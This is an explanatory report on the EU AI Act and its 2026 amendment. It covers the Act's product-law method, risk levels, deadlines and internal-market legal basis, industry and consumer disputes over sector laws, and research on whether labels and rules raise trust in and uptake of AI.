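# The EU AI Act as one set of safety rules for Europe: its purpose, its duties and its critics

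## What the AI Act is and how European product law works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law that sets common rules for artificial intelligence sold or used in the EU's 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. A second law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote parts of it in July 2026. Officials call that law the Digital Omnibus on AI, and this report calls it the 2026 amendment.

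In the Act's opening article, legislators set out to make the EU's internal market work better, encourage more people to take up trustworthy AI, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The article appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the whole Act with every later change marked. Industry groups complain that the Act costs firms too much and repeats duties they already have under other laws. Civil society organisations complain that it protects people too little, because it leaves out too many systems and trusts too many companies to check their own work.

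Most of the Act is product law. It regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys and lifts, as products that somebody makes, checks and puts on sale.

### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can both amend a proposal, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council then made several changes, including adding a new chapter on large general models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament approved the amended Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it in May.

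The 2026 amendment took the same route in under eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the institutions then separated the AI part and sped up its passage so that new deadlines would take effect before the old ones arrived. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the two institutions signed on 8 July, according to the opening pages of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

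Both laws are regulations. The EU can also legislate by directive, which sets a goal and leaves each country to reach it through its own national law. A regulation doesn't need a national law to take effect. According to the European Commission's guide to the types of EU law, it binds in full and applies uniformly in every member state as soon as it enters into force. A software company in Portugal and a court in Finland therefore work from the same AI Act. Each national government must still appoint the authorities that will supervise the rules and pass its own law on penalties.

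### How the EU regulates a toy

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the general method for product safety that the EU adopted in 2008. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists the AI Act among thirty pieces of legislation that use this method, on goods including fireworks, lifts, batteries and medical devices. The central idea is to put essential requirements in the law and leave technical specifications to standards. Orgalim's *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, a guide from an association of technology industries, traces this separation to legislation of the mid-1980s.

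EU toy law, for example, contains an essential requirement that toys for children under three must not have small parts on which a child could choke. The law does not specify how small is too small, so the manufacturer of a wooden train for two-year-olds turns to a technical standard, EN 71, which describes a test cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat. If a wheel comes off and fits inside the cylinder, the train fails the test.

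European standards bodies write such standards, known as harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the train meets the requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer with an unusual design may prove its safety in another way, though this is usually more trouble.

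Before the train goes on sale, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check of the product against the requirements. It may do this itself if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that the national authorities have designated for the job. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the toy. Those letters are the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though shoppers sometimes take them for an official seal of approval. For many toys, no outsider has examined the product before it is sold.

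Much therefore depends on later checks by market surveillance authorities. In each country, these authorities take products from shops and ports, test them, and can order a company to fix a product, stop selling it or recall it.

Industry likes the arrangement because standards can keep up with technology without changes to the law, a point Orgalim makes for its members. The European Commission has evaluated the framework and judged it effective and efficient. The evaluation drew on replies from almost 200 interested parties, a public consultation with 125 participants and other research, so it is probably better evidence of how people who use the framework find it than of how many accidents it prevents. The Commission's main doubt was about relevance, since the framework might need updating to deal with digital products and complicated supply chains, and AI involves both. The Commission's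 work programme for 2026 includes a review of the framework together with the EU's laws on standards and market surveillance, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as the "European product act". The method behind the AI Act may therefore change while companies are still learning to apply it.

For the AI systems it treats most strictly, the AI Act follows the same steps as toy law. The law sets essential requirements, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC supply the detail. The company assesses its system or has a notified body do so, then adds the CE marking. Authorities check what is on the market. These steps suit AI less well than toys. Toy law deals with health and safety, and a laboratory can measure whether a wheel fits in a cylinder. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, for which there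 is no equivalent test. Unlike toy law, it places duties on the organisations that use AI as well as on those that make and sell it.

### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Suppose a software company sells a tool for screening CVs. An employer uploads a few hundred job applications, and the tool scores and ranks the applicants. The software company pays another firm for access to a language model instead of training its own, and adds its own instructions, scoring method and interface for recruiters.

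The finished tool is an AI system. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers "from the input" how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. The ranking tool infers how to rank CVs, while a simple filter that rejects every CV without the word "accountant" only applies a rule that a programmer wrote.

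The underlying language model is a general-purpose AI model, which means it can perform many different tasks competently and be built into many different systems. The same model might translate contracts for one customer and write computer code for another. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) stress that when a product is built on someone else's model, the Act regulates the product and the model separately, in different chapters, and a different company is often responsible for each.

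A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software company is the provider of the screening tool, and the firm that trained the language model is the provider of the model. The employer is a deployer, an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. Private use does not make someone a deployer, so an applicant who polishes a CV with a chatbot at home is not one. The Act calls the applicants whom the tool ranks affected persons.

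One company can hold several of these roles. An employer is both provider and deployer if it pays a contractor to build a screening tool and then runs it under its own name. So is a model developer that launches its own recruitment product and uses it to hire staff.

### The levels of risk

A provider's or deployer's duties under the Act depend mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. General-purpose models have separate rules.

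| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools, apart from medical or safety uses | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way |
| High-risk | CV screening; exam scoring; credit scoring; AI safety parts in certain products | Strict requirements and a conformity assessment before sale; duties for deployers |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; tools that generate images or video | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
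| No specific duties | Spam filters; AI in video games | No requirements for the system itself |
| Separate track: general-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation and other duties for the model's provider, with more for models that pose systemic risk |

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A high-risk system is one that the law permits under its strictest requirements, and there are two ways a system can fall into this category. Annex I lists product laws, including those on toys and lifts, and an AI system may be high-risk because it is part of a product those laws cover. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications", so the screening tool is high-risk. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

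This result has little to do with the technology inside the tool. Nannini and colleagues compare common kinds of AI agent, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement, and find that most share the same basic design around a language model. Yet an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while in their table an agent that drafts sales emails is subject only to the Act's transparency duties and whatever other EU laws require. They wrote in April 2026, and the amendment that July left recruitment on the list of high-risk uses.

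The levels also overlap. If the screening tool interviews applicants by chat, its provider must meet the high-risk duties and also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. Even at the bottom level, every provider and deployer must take some steps to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### The calendar

The dates now in force come from the amended Act and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

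| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on staff knowledge of AI, and the original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the model duties, the bans and the other rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A further ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
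| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

Guides from before July 2026 give earlier dates for the last two rows: 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Parliament and the Council postponed both dates because technical standards and national preparations were running late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

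The companies in the CV example face different deadlines. The firm behind the language model has had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. If the firm released the model before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The company that sells the screening tool has until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. It may have longer, because under Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market by the date its rules begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

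A company with a nearly finished tool thus has some reason to launch it before December 2027. It is hard to say how long the advantage would last, since a provider that keeps rebuilding its product around newer language models may soon change the product enough to lose it.

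## One market, one set of rules: the argument and where it holds

The EU has a single AI law because of trade. The company behind the CV-screening tool will probably want customers in more than one country, and the Commission's case for the AI Act starts there. The Commission also hoped safety rules would make people more willing to trust AI, but 27 good national laws might have done that just as well.

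### The Commission's reasoning in 2021

The European Commission made the case for common rules in the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its April 2021 proposal. Some member states were already considering their own rules to keep AI safe and protect fundamental rights. The Commission expected those rules to differ on what a system must do, how companies could market and use it, who would be liable for harm and which authorities would supervise. AI products and services cross borders easily, so these differences would split the market along national lines and leave companies and users unsure which rules applied. With common duties, a company could comply once and sell throughout the EU. The Commission also thought that differing national laws would protect people badly, though it explained this less fully.

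Parliament and the Council kept this reasoning in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. Recital 3 repeats the prediction that national rules would diverge. *Recital 8*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, describes the bargain, in which common rules secure a high level of protection and the systems they cover benefit from the free movement of goods and services.

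The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared its plan for regulating AI with three alternatives. One was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, which would have left governments free to add binding rules. Another was mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk, which would have burdened spam filters as well as surgical robots. The third was to regulate AI sector by sector, as problems came up in each. The Commission preferred one law across all sectors, with strict duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Five years later, much of European industry asked for something close to the sector-by-sector option.

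Suppose the EU had done nothing and three countries had passed their own laws on recruitment software. France might require the CV company to publish its scoring method, Germany might require a certificate from a German testing body, and Spain might require a yearly bias audit using its own measure of fairness. The company would then need three sets of documents, perhaps three versions of the tool, and legal advice in the other 24 countries to confirm that nothing applied there. Much of the cost in each country would be the same however many employers there bought the tool, so a small company might not sell in Slovenia or Malta. Under the Act, from December 2027, the CV company prepares one set of technical documents, carries out one conformity assessment, adds one CE marking and can offer the tool in all 27 countries.

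The size of the saving depends on what the countries would otherwise have done. If 24 of them would never have passed a law, a company that sells in only one of those 24 gains nothing from uniformity and takes on duties it would not have had. The more national laws the common rules replace, the more they favour companies that trade across borders.

### Articles 114 and 16

The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it the power in the treaties, and no treaty article mentions AI. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council align national laws so that the internal market works. Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes this as a flexible, functional power that legislators can use on a wide range of subjects, as long as they can link them to the internal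 market. Some lawyers worry that this flexibility lets the EU gradually move into areas where the member states never gave it power.

Article 16, on personal data, is a supporting legal basis. Recital 3 lists three sets of law enforcement rules that rest on it, which cover identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, assessing individuals for risk, and sorting people into categories by biometric data. Because Denmark and Ireland have special positions in EU police and justice matters, these rules do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part, under recitals 40 and 41. The EU therefore never had a fully single set of rules for police use of AI.

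### What a country may no longer demand

When EU law fully settles a matter, national governments lose the power to keep or add their own rules on it, which lawyers call pre-emption. According to *Recital 1* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The 2021 draft, reproduced by EU Monitor, contained the same words.

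Once the high-risk rules apply, Spain cannot make the CV company pass an extra audit before it sells the tool, and Germany cannot insist on a German certificate. If either country had such a law, its courts could not apply it. A national authority can still act against a particular system that proves dangerous. Under Article 82, it can order the provider to deal with a risk even if the system meets every requirement, and the Commission then reviews whether the order was justified.

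Article 114 allows a country to introduce a stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, the problem is specific to that country, and the Commission approves. Few concerns about recruitment software would meet these conditions.

### A predicted problem

In 2021 the Commission was mostly predicting that national rules would divide the market. Its memorandum refers to "some Member States" without naming a country or a law. Its February 2020 White Paper on AI had given specific examples: an advisory commission in Germany had recommended five levels of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype seal for data ethics, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. None of these kept a foreign product off the market.

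EU legislators may act against future obstacles to trade if those obstacles are likely and the measure aims to prevent them. Marusvić traces this rule to a case about tobacco advertising at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In a later case brought by Inuit organisations, the Court added that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation, without saying which countries' laws were the problem or how many there were, and Recital 3 of the AI Act closely fits that description.

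It is harder to establish whether the prediction was right, because national governments had less reason to write their own laws once the Commission had announced an EU one. Without that announcement, some would probably have done so, given how much interest they were already showing. Nobody can say whether the number would have been three or twenty, and the benefit to the CV company depends on that number.

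### Using a market power to protect rights

A more basic objection is that the Act's real purpose is to protect rights and that trade is incidental. The Act deals with privacy, discrimination and human dignity, which Europeans usually protect through human rights law. In the tobacco advertising case, the Court struck down a broad advertising ban because its connection with the market was too weak, and Marusvić notes that somebody might attack the AI Act in the same way. She also gives the answer, which is that the Act prevents national AI rules from diverging and in that sense builds a common market.

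The answer is probably the stronger of the two. The Court has held several times that legislators may give decisive weight to another aim, such as public health, if a measure actually helps the market. With AI, it is also hard to separate helping the market from protecting people. A duty to test the CV tool for bias protects applicants, and it is the kind of duty on which 27 national laws would have differed. The legal basis looks weaker for provisions further from trade, such as the duty on public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. The two-month period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024, so the question can now reach the Court only through a case in a national court.

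Parliament and the Council went further with the 2026 amendment, which they based on Article 114 alone even though it widens the circumstances in which companies may use sensitive personal data to look for bias.

Marusvić's other concern would remain even if every court upheld the Act. A law that rests on the market tends to handle rights through technical procedures such as conformity assessments, and she finds that the Act gives slightly more weight to safety than to fundamental rights. A company can complete such a procedure and still sell a tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

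### Whether the Act blocks stronger protection

The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, feared that the EU would stop its members from protecting people better. The draft placed most of its duties on high-risk systems but announced harmonised rules for all AI systems, which it defined very broadly. Product laws of this type don't normally harmonise areas where they impose no requirements. If the AI Act did, a country could not regulate the sale of low-risk systems, even though the EU had set almost no rules for them. A government that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems, or make them accessible to disabled people, would have to use the narrow exceptions in Article 114. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted the case for uniform rules on high-risk systems, where requirements are complex, but found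 it hard to justify a "cliff edge" between those rules and almost none.

The two scholars were less certain about national rules on how people use AI, because earlier laws of this type had placed no duties on users. The Court had faced a similar problem in a case involving Philip Morris, where it found that a tobacco directive harmonised only certain aspects of packaging and left countries free to go further on others. But that directive referred expressly to "certain" aspects and had a clause allowing stricter national rules. The draft AI Act had no equivalent provisions covering its whole scope, so the scholars doubted whether France's transparency rules for public-sector algorithms would survive.

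The final Act addresses part of this criticism. Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that national law places on deployers, which should include those on French public bodies that use AI. Article 2(11) lets countries give workers more protection. Recital 8 refers to rules for "certain AI systems", which gives courts some support for a narrow reading of the field the Act harmonises.

The Act still prevents member states from restricting sales of low-risk systems. A defender of the Act would answer that these systems need no national barriers because their risk is low, and that the EU can change the rules when it has to. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and Parliament and the Council added a further ban through the 2026 amendment. That answer is fair where the member states agree, but a country that notices a problem first must persuade the others, and people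 there go without the protection while it tries.

Even where governments remain free to regulate how AI is used, companies can challenge the rules they make. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that a national limit on using a product can count as a barrier to trade if it directly and substantially hinders access to the market. The government must then justify the limit. In *Viking* and *Laval*, the Court applied free movement law against trade unions' collective action, so there is a real risk that companies will challenge national rules about AI at work.

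### Where rules still differ between countries

Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI. A country could require the works council's consent before an employer uses AI to assess staff, or perhaps forbid some uses. The CV company could still offer its tool there, but might find few buyers. It isn't clear how far this freedom extends to recruitment, because the article refers to workers and a job applicant is not yet a worker.

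The Act more openly lets countries differ on police use of biometrics. Under Article 5, the police may use live facial recognition in public places only if their country has passed a law that allows it, and only within the Act's limits. A country may set stricter limits or not allow it at all, so police in one country could be barred from using a system that is lawful for police in another.

Italy has gone furthest with a general law on AI, Law 132 of September 2025. Employers must tell workers about certain uses of AI, and lawyers and other professionals must tell their clients. The law reserves judicial decisions for judges, requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes of someone without their consent. To avoid pre-emption, Article 3 provides that the law adds no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those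 in the AI Act. Most of the Italian law's duties fall on people who use AI, where the Act leaves governments the most room to set their own rules.

Identical duties can also mean different things in practice. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the AI Office, warn in *MARLA* that harmonisation fails if each country turns the same requirement into different tests. Uneven national enforcement could have a similar effect.

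### Other EU laws on the same system

The AI Act was meant to apply alongside other EU laws that cover AI. The CV tool handles personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in full. An employer may have to assess the tool's effects under both laws. Since the 2026 amendment, an organisation that must assess effects on fundamental rights can refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

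Large online platforms already have to assess and reduce risks under the Digital Services Act. If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the Commission now supervises it under the AI Act too, starting from the platform's existing risk assessment and audit. Authorities must also take into account earlier fines for the same conduct. The AI Act goes further on cybersecurity, where a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

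Where the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR, both laws apply but the company saves some paperwork, while a single check can satisfy both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) urged legislators to separate measures that only remove duplication from those that change how much protection people get. They recommended using guidance, standards and templates where possible and reopening the structure of the laws only where necessary. The distinction between removing duplication and changing protection proved hard to apply to products that already had their own safety laws.

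### Two groups of product laws

Annex I divides those laws into two sections. Section A contains laws based on the New Legislative Framework, such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. If an AI system in one of these products is high-risk, the Act's requirements apply to it directly, alongside the product law. Section B contains laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, most of which require approval from authorities or designated bodies. Very little of the Act applies to those products directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law.

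In March 2026, 45 industry associations asked legislators to move products from Section A to Section B, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act*. Their letter, *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), came from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and its signatories included makers of medical devices, machinery and cars. The signatories complained of "a double or even triple layer of regulation". Two weeks later Parliament took up the idea and voted to move every law in Section A.

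The industry case is strongest on specifics. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) first states that a maker of industrial robots must run two separate conformity assessments that cannot be merged, but later acknowledges that under Article 43(3) the maker follows the procedure in its own sector's law, and that one notified body can check both sets of requirements. The Commission had planned it that way since 2021. The remaining complaint is narrower but serious. Medical device law already requires risk management, but it uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act, so a manufacturer has to satisfy two overlapping texts. A notified body can check the AI requirements only after a separate review of its own competence, and DIGITALEUROPE reports that only about 20 of 44 medical device bodies planned to apply for designation under the Act. Manufacturers who would normally assess their own products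 also need AI standards to do so, and those standards were late.

Consumer groups denied that there was much duplication to remove. In BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation and three other groups argued that the laws in Section A mostly don't address AI's particular risks. They said that writing AI requirements into about twelve laws, each with its own scope, definitions and enforcement, would create a patchwork with no common baseline. HOPE (2026), the European hospital federation, also signed a call to keep Section A. TÜV AI.Lab, from the German testing industry, had found that 11 of the 12 laws contained no requirements specific to AI, and testing companies warned of a gap of five to ten years. These companies had a financial interest, since they sell the assessments that manufacturers would like to avoid.

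DIGITALEUROPE replied that the finding described the laws before the Commission had added anything to them. The Commission could add to them through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers in an existing law, which is quicker than passing twelve new laws. To keep the rules consistent across sectors, Parliament had proposed that sector rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act's requirements. That wording would still allow a sector's rules to be weaker than the Act's.

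Both camps complained of fragmentation, though of a different kind from the one the Commission feared in 2021. The product laws are also EU laws, so a robot maker would still face common requirements across the EU after a move to Section B. But a company that sells the same AI component to makers of robots, medical scanners and lifts might have to meet three versions of the requirements. People's protection could also depend on which kind of product harmed them.

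### Machinery moves, and a power to remove duplicates

In the final amendment, Parliament and the Council moved only machinery to Section B and gave the Commission firmer instructions for machinery than for the sectors already there.

| | Section A, such as medical devices | Section B, such as aircraft | Machinery since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements come from | The AI Act itself | Detailed rules under the sector's own law | Machinery law, after the Commission amends it |
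| What the Commission must do | Issue guidelines on avoiding duplication | Take the Act's requirements into account | Reflect the Act's requirements and keep protection consistent with it |
| Date | Applies from 2 August 2028 | No deadline in the Act | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The legal explainer *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection for machinery was moved rather than dropped. This is true of most of manufacturers' duties. The Commission must carry over the requirements for the AI system itself and those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

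The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. A factory that runs a robot with an AI safety function therefore appears to be exempt from those duties, although workplace safety law still applies. German trade unions had warned before the vote that workers near such machines would lose protection, and the omission gives that warning some support.

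Not all machinery makers liked how the idea developed. During the negotiations, VDMA, the German machinery association, complained that legislators had attached complicated new provisions to the move. It preferred to keep the original rules if they could not agree on a real simplification.

For the eleven product laws left in Section A, the amendment instead adds Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties in the AI Act where one of those laws already gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that name the systems, the duties and the conditions. Either Parliament or the Council can block these acts.

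To decide which AI Act duties to waive for a company that makes software to read X-rays, the Commission would have to compare the Act's risk management rules with those in medical device law. If medical device law covers a scanner that breaks down but not a model that misses tumours more often in women than in men, the Commission could waive only the duties that overlap. BEUC and its allies maintain that the product laws contain almost nothing equivalent to the AI Act's duties. If they are right, the Commission will be able to waive few duties lawfully, and manufacturers will get little relief.

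## Whether safety rules make people and firms more willing to use AI

The Commission also expected common rules to make people more willing to use AI. In its 2020 White Paper, it called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*). Recital 8 of the Act lists "development, use and uptake" among the law's aims, and the Commission now tells the public that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

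The reasoning is that an employer who cannot tell whether a CV-screening tool is safe puts off buying it, but buys once the law makes every provider meet a minimum standard and the CE marking shows that the tool meets it. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, told IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, that products must meet minimum standards "for there to be trust between companies and citizens".

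For that to work, the quality of AI systems must be hard to judge, and people must use less AI as a result. They must also notice the marking and believe it, and the marking must be accurate. Researchers have evidence on most of these points, but none on the Act's own marking, which no AI system has to carry until December 2027.

### Sound tools and poor ones

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe the problem of hidden quality, which applies equally to recruitment software.

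Suppose a sound CV-screening tool is worth €10,000 a year to an employer and costs €7,000 to supply. A poor one, which ranks good applicants too low, is worth €2,000 and costs €1,000. Half the tools on sale are poor, and employers can't tell which. The average tool is then worth €6,000, so a careful employer will pay no more than that. Providers of sound tools can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, even though a sound tool is worth €3,000 more to an employer than it costs to supply. Employers work out that only poor tools remain and will then pay €2,000 at most.

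Suppose a law keeps poor tools off the market, and complying with it raises the cost of a sound tool by €1,500, to €8,500. Employers will pay up to €10,000 for a sound tool, so sellers offer them again. Sellers won't do so if compliance costs more than €3,000, or if poor tools that carry the marking anyway make up more than about 19% of those on sale, because the average value of a tool then drops below €8,500.

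The result depends on the share of tools that are poor. If only a third had been poor, the average would have been about €7,300 and the sound providers would have stayed in the market without any law. Sellers can also reassure customers themselves with free trials, guarantees and references. These work best against faults that a buyer eventually notices. An employer will soon notice if a new tool keeps crashing, but will probably never learn that it ranked an excellent applicant 200th.

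When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, the applicants are more at risk than the employer. A company may be content with a tool that treats older applicants unfairly, as long as the shortlist looks good. The case for protecting those applicants doesn't depend on whether safety rules increase the use of AI.

### Do people hold back?

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were poor. Some participants saw nothing about quality, some saw each system's accuracy score, and one group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which affected how well the system would handle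 new cases.

Participants without any information used AI too little when few systems were poor, much as the Commission would expect, but too much when many were poor. Disclosing accuracy scores helped people choose better systems, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor ones, but did not change how often they used AI. Even the fully informed group handed over only about 58% of its decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the case for the Act as protection more than the case for it as a way to spread AI.

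Surveys also show that some people use AI without being willing to trust it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, but 66% used it regularly. The Commission's Special Eurobarometer, published in February 2025, interviewed more than 26,000 people in the EU. It found that 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, while more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively.

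These answers give politicians a good reason to regulate AI, since most people want it regulated. They are weaker evidence that people are waiting for regulation before they use AI. Questions about AI in general also reveal little about attitudes to any one product, because somebody may distrust "AI" and still rely on a translation app every day. Laux and colleagues criticize many surveys in their field for this.

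### What labels do

A label can sometimes help when people cannot see the quality of an AI system for themselves. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and surveyed 302 more. They found that a certification label raised both trust and stated willingness to use AI.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. It asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Another got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections. A third group was told that the AI adviser had been mathematically proved correct, and a fourth got a certified human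 adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences among the three AI groups were small enough to be chance. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, but the certificate had not produced that trust. The money was imaginary, and the description of the certificate included a warning that it did not guarantee the adviser would work correctly, which may have put people off. However, an honest description of the CE marking would need a similar warning.

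The effect of a label also depends on who issues it. In Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues' *In seal we trust?* (2024), seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Wording alone seems to have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change how people judged particular driving scenarios.

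The most encouraging recent result comes from a study of graded labels, which the EU AI Act doesn't use. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label similar to the Nutri-Score on European food. Better grades raised people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. The Act's CE marking is the same for a tool that barely meets the requirements and one that far exceeds them, so a careful provider gets no extra credit.

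Participants in the same study rated products without a label about as highly as products with a middling grade, so unlike the careful employer in the example, they did not assume the worst. Pfeuffer also cites earlier research in which people often presumed, without good grounds, that safeguards for AI in healthcare and recruitment already existed. People who already believe the law protects them have little reason to change their behaviour when it begins to do so.

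### Business use of AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the share of them that used AI in each of four years. These figures can be compared with the Act's progress.

| Year | Businesses using AI | State of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | Commission publishes its proposal |
| 2023 | 8.1% | Parliament and Council still negotiating |
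| 2024 | 13.5% | Enters into force in August; no duties apply yet |
| 2025 | 20% | First bans and staff-knowledge duty from February; duties for general-purpose models from August |

Business use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, before any provider had to meet the Act's main duties, the high-risk requirements. ChatGPT had been released in late 2022, and better and cheaper models are a much more likely cause of the growth than the Act. The prospect of regulation may have reassured some firms, but it may equally have made others wait, and the yearly totals don't show either effect separately.

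The differences in AI use within the EU are also hard to explain by a law that all member states share. In 2025 about 8.6% of Bulgarian businesses used AI, while *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) puts the German figure at 26%. Among German firms, the share rose from 23% of those with 10 to 49 employees to 57% of the largest. Larger firms have more money and specialist staff, which fits the reasons businesses give for not using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports from Eurostat's 2025 data that the main barriers were a lack of technical expertise, worries about data privacy and legal uncertainty.

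Safety rules won't give small firms the engineers they lack. The Act might help most by reducing legal uncertainty, because a company that knows what it must do can plan for it. But a new law also creates uncertainty until standards and guidance explain it, and legislators changed this one at the last minute. The survey answer doesn't show whether firms wanted more rules, fewer rules or just rules that didn't change.

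### Trustworthy, or acceptably risky

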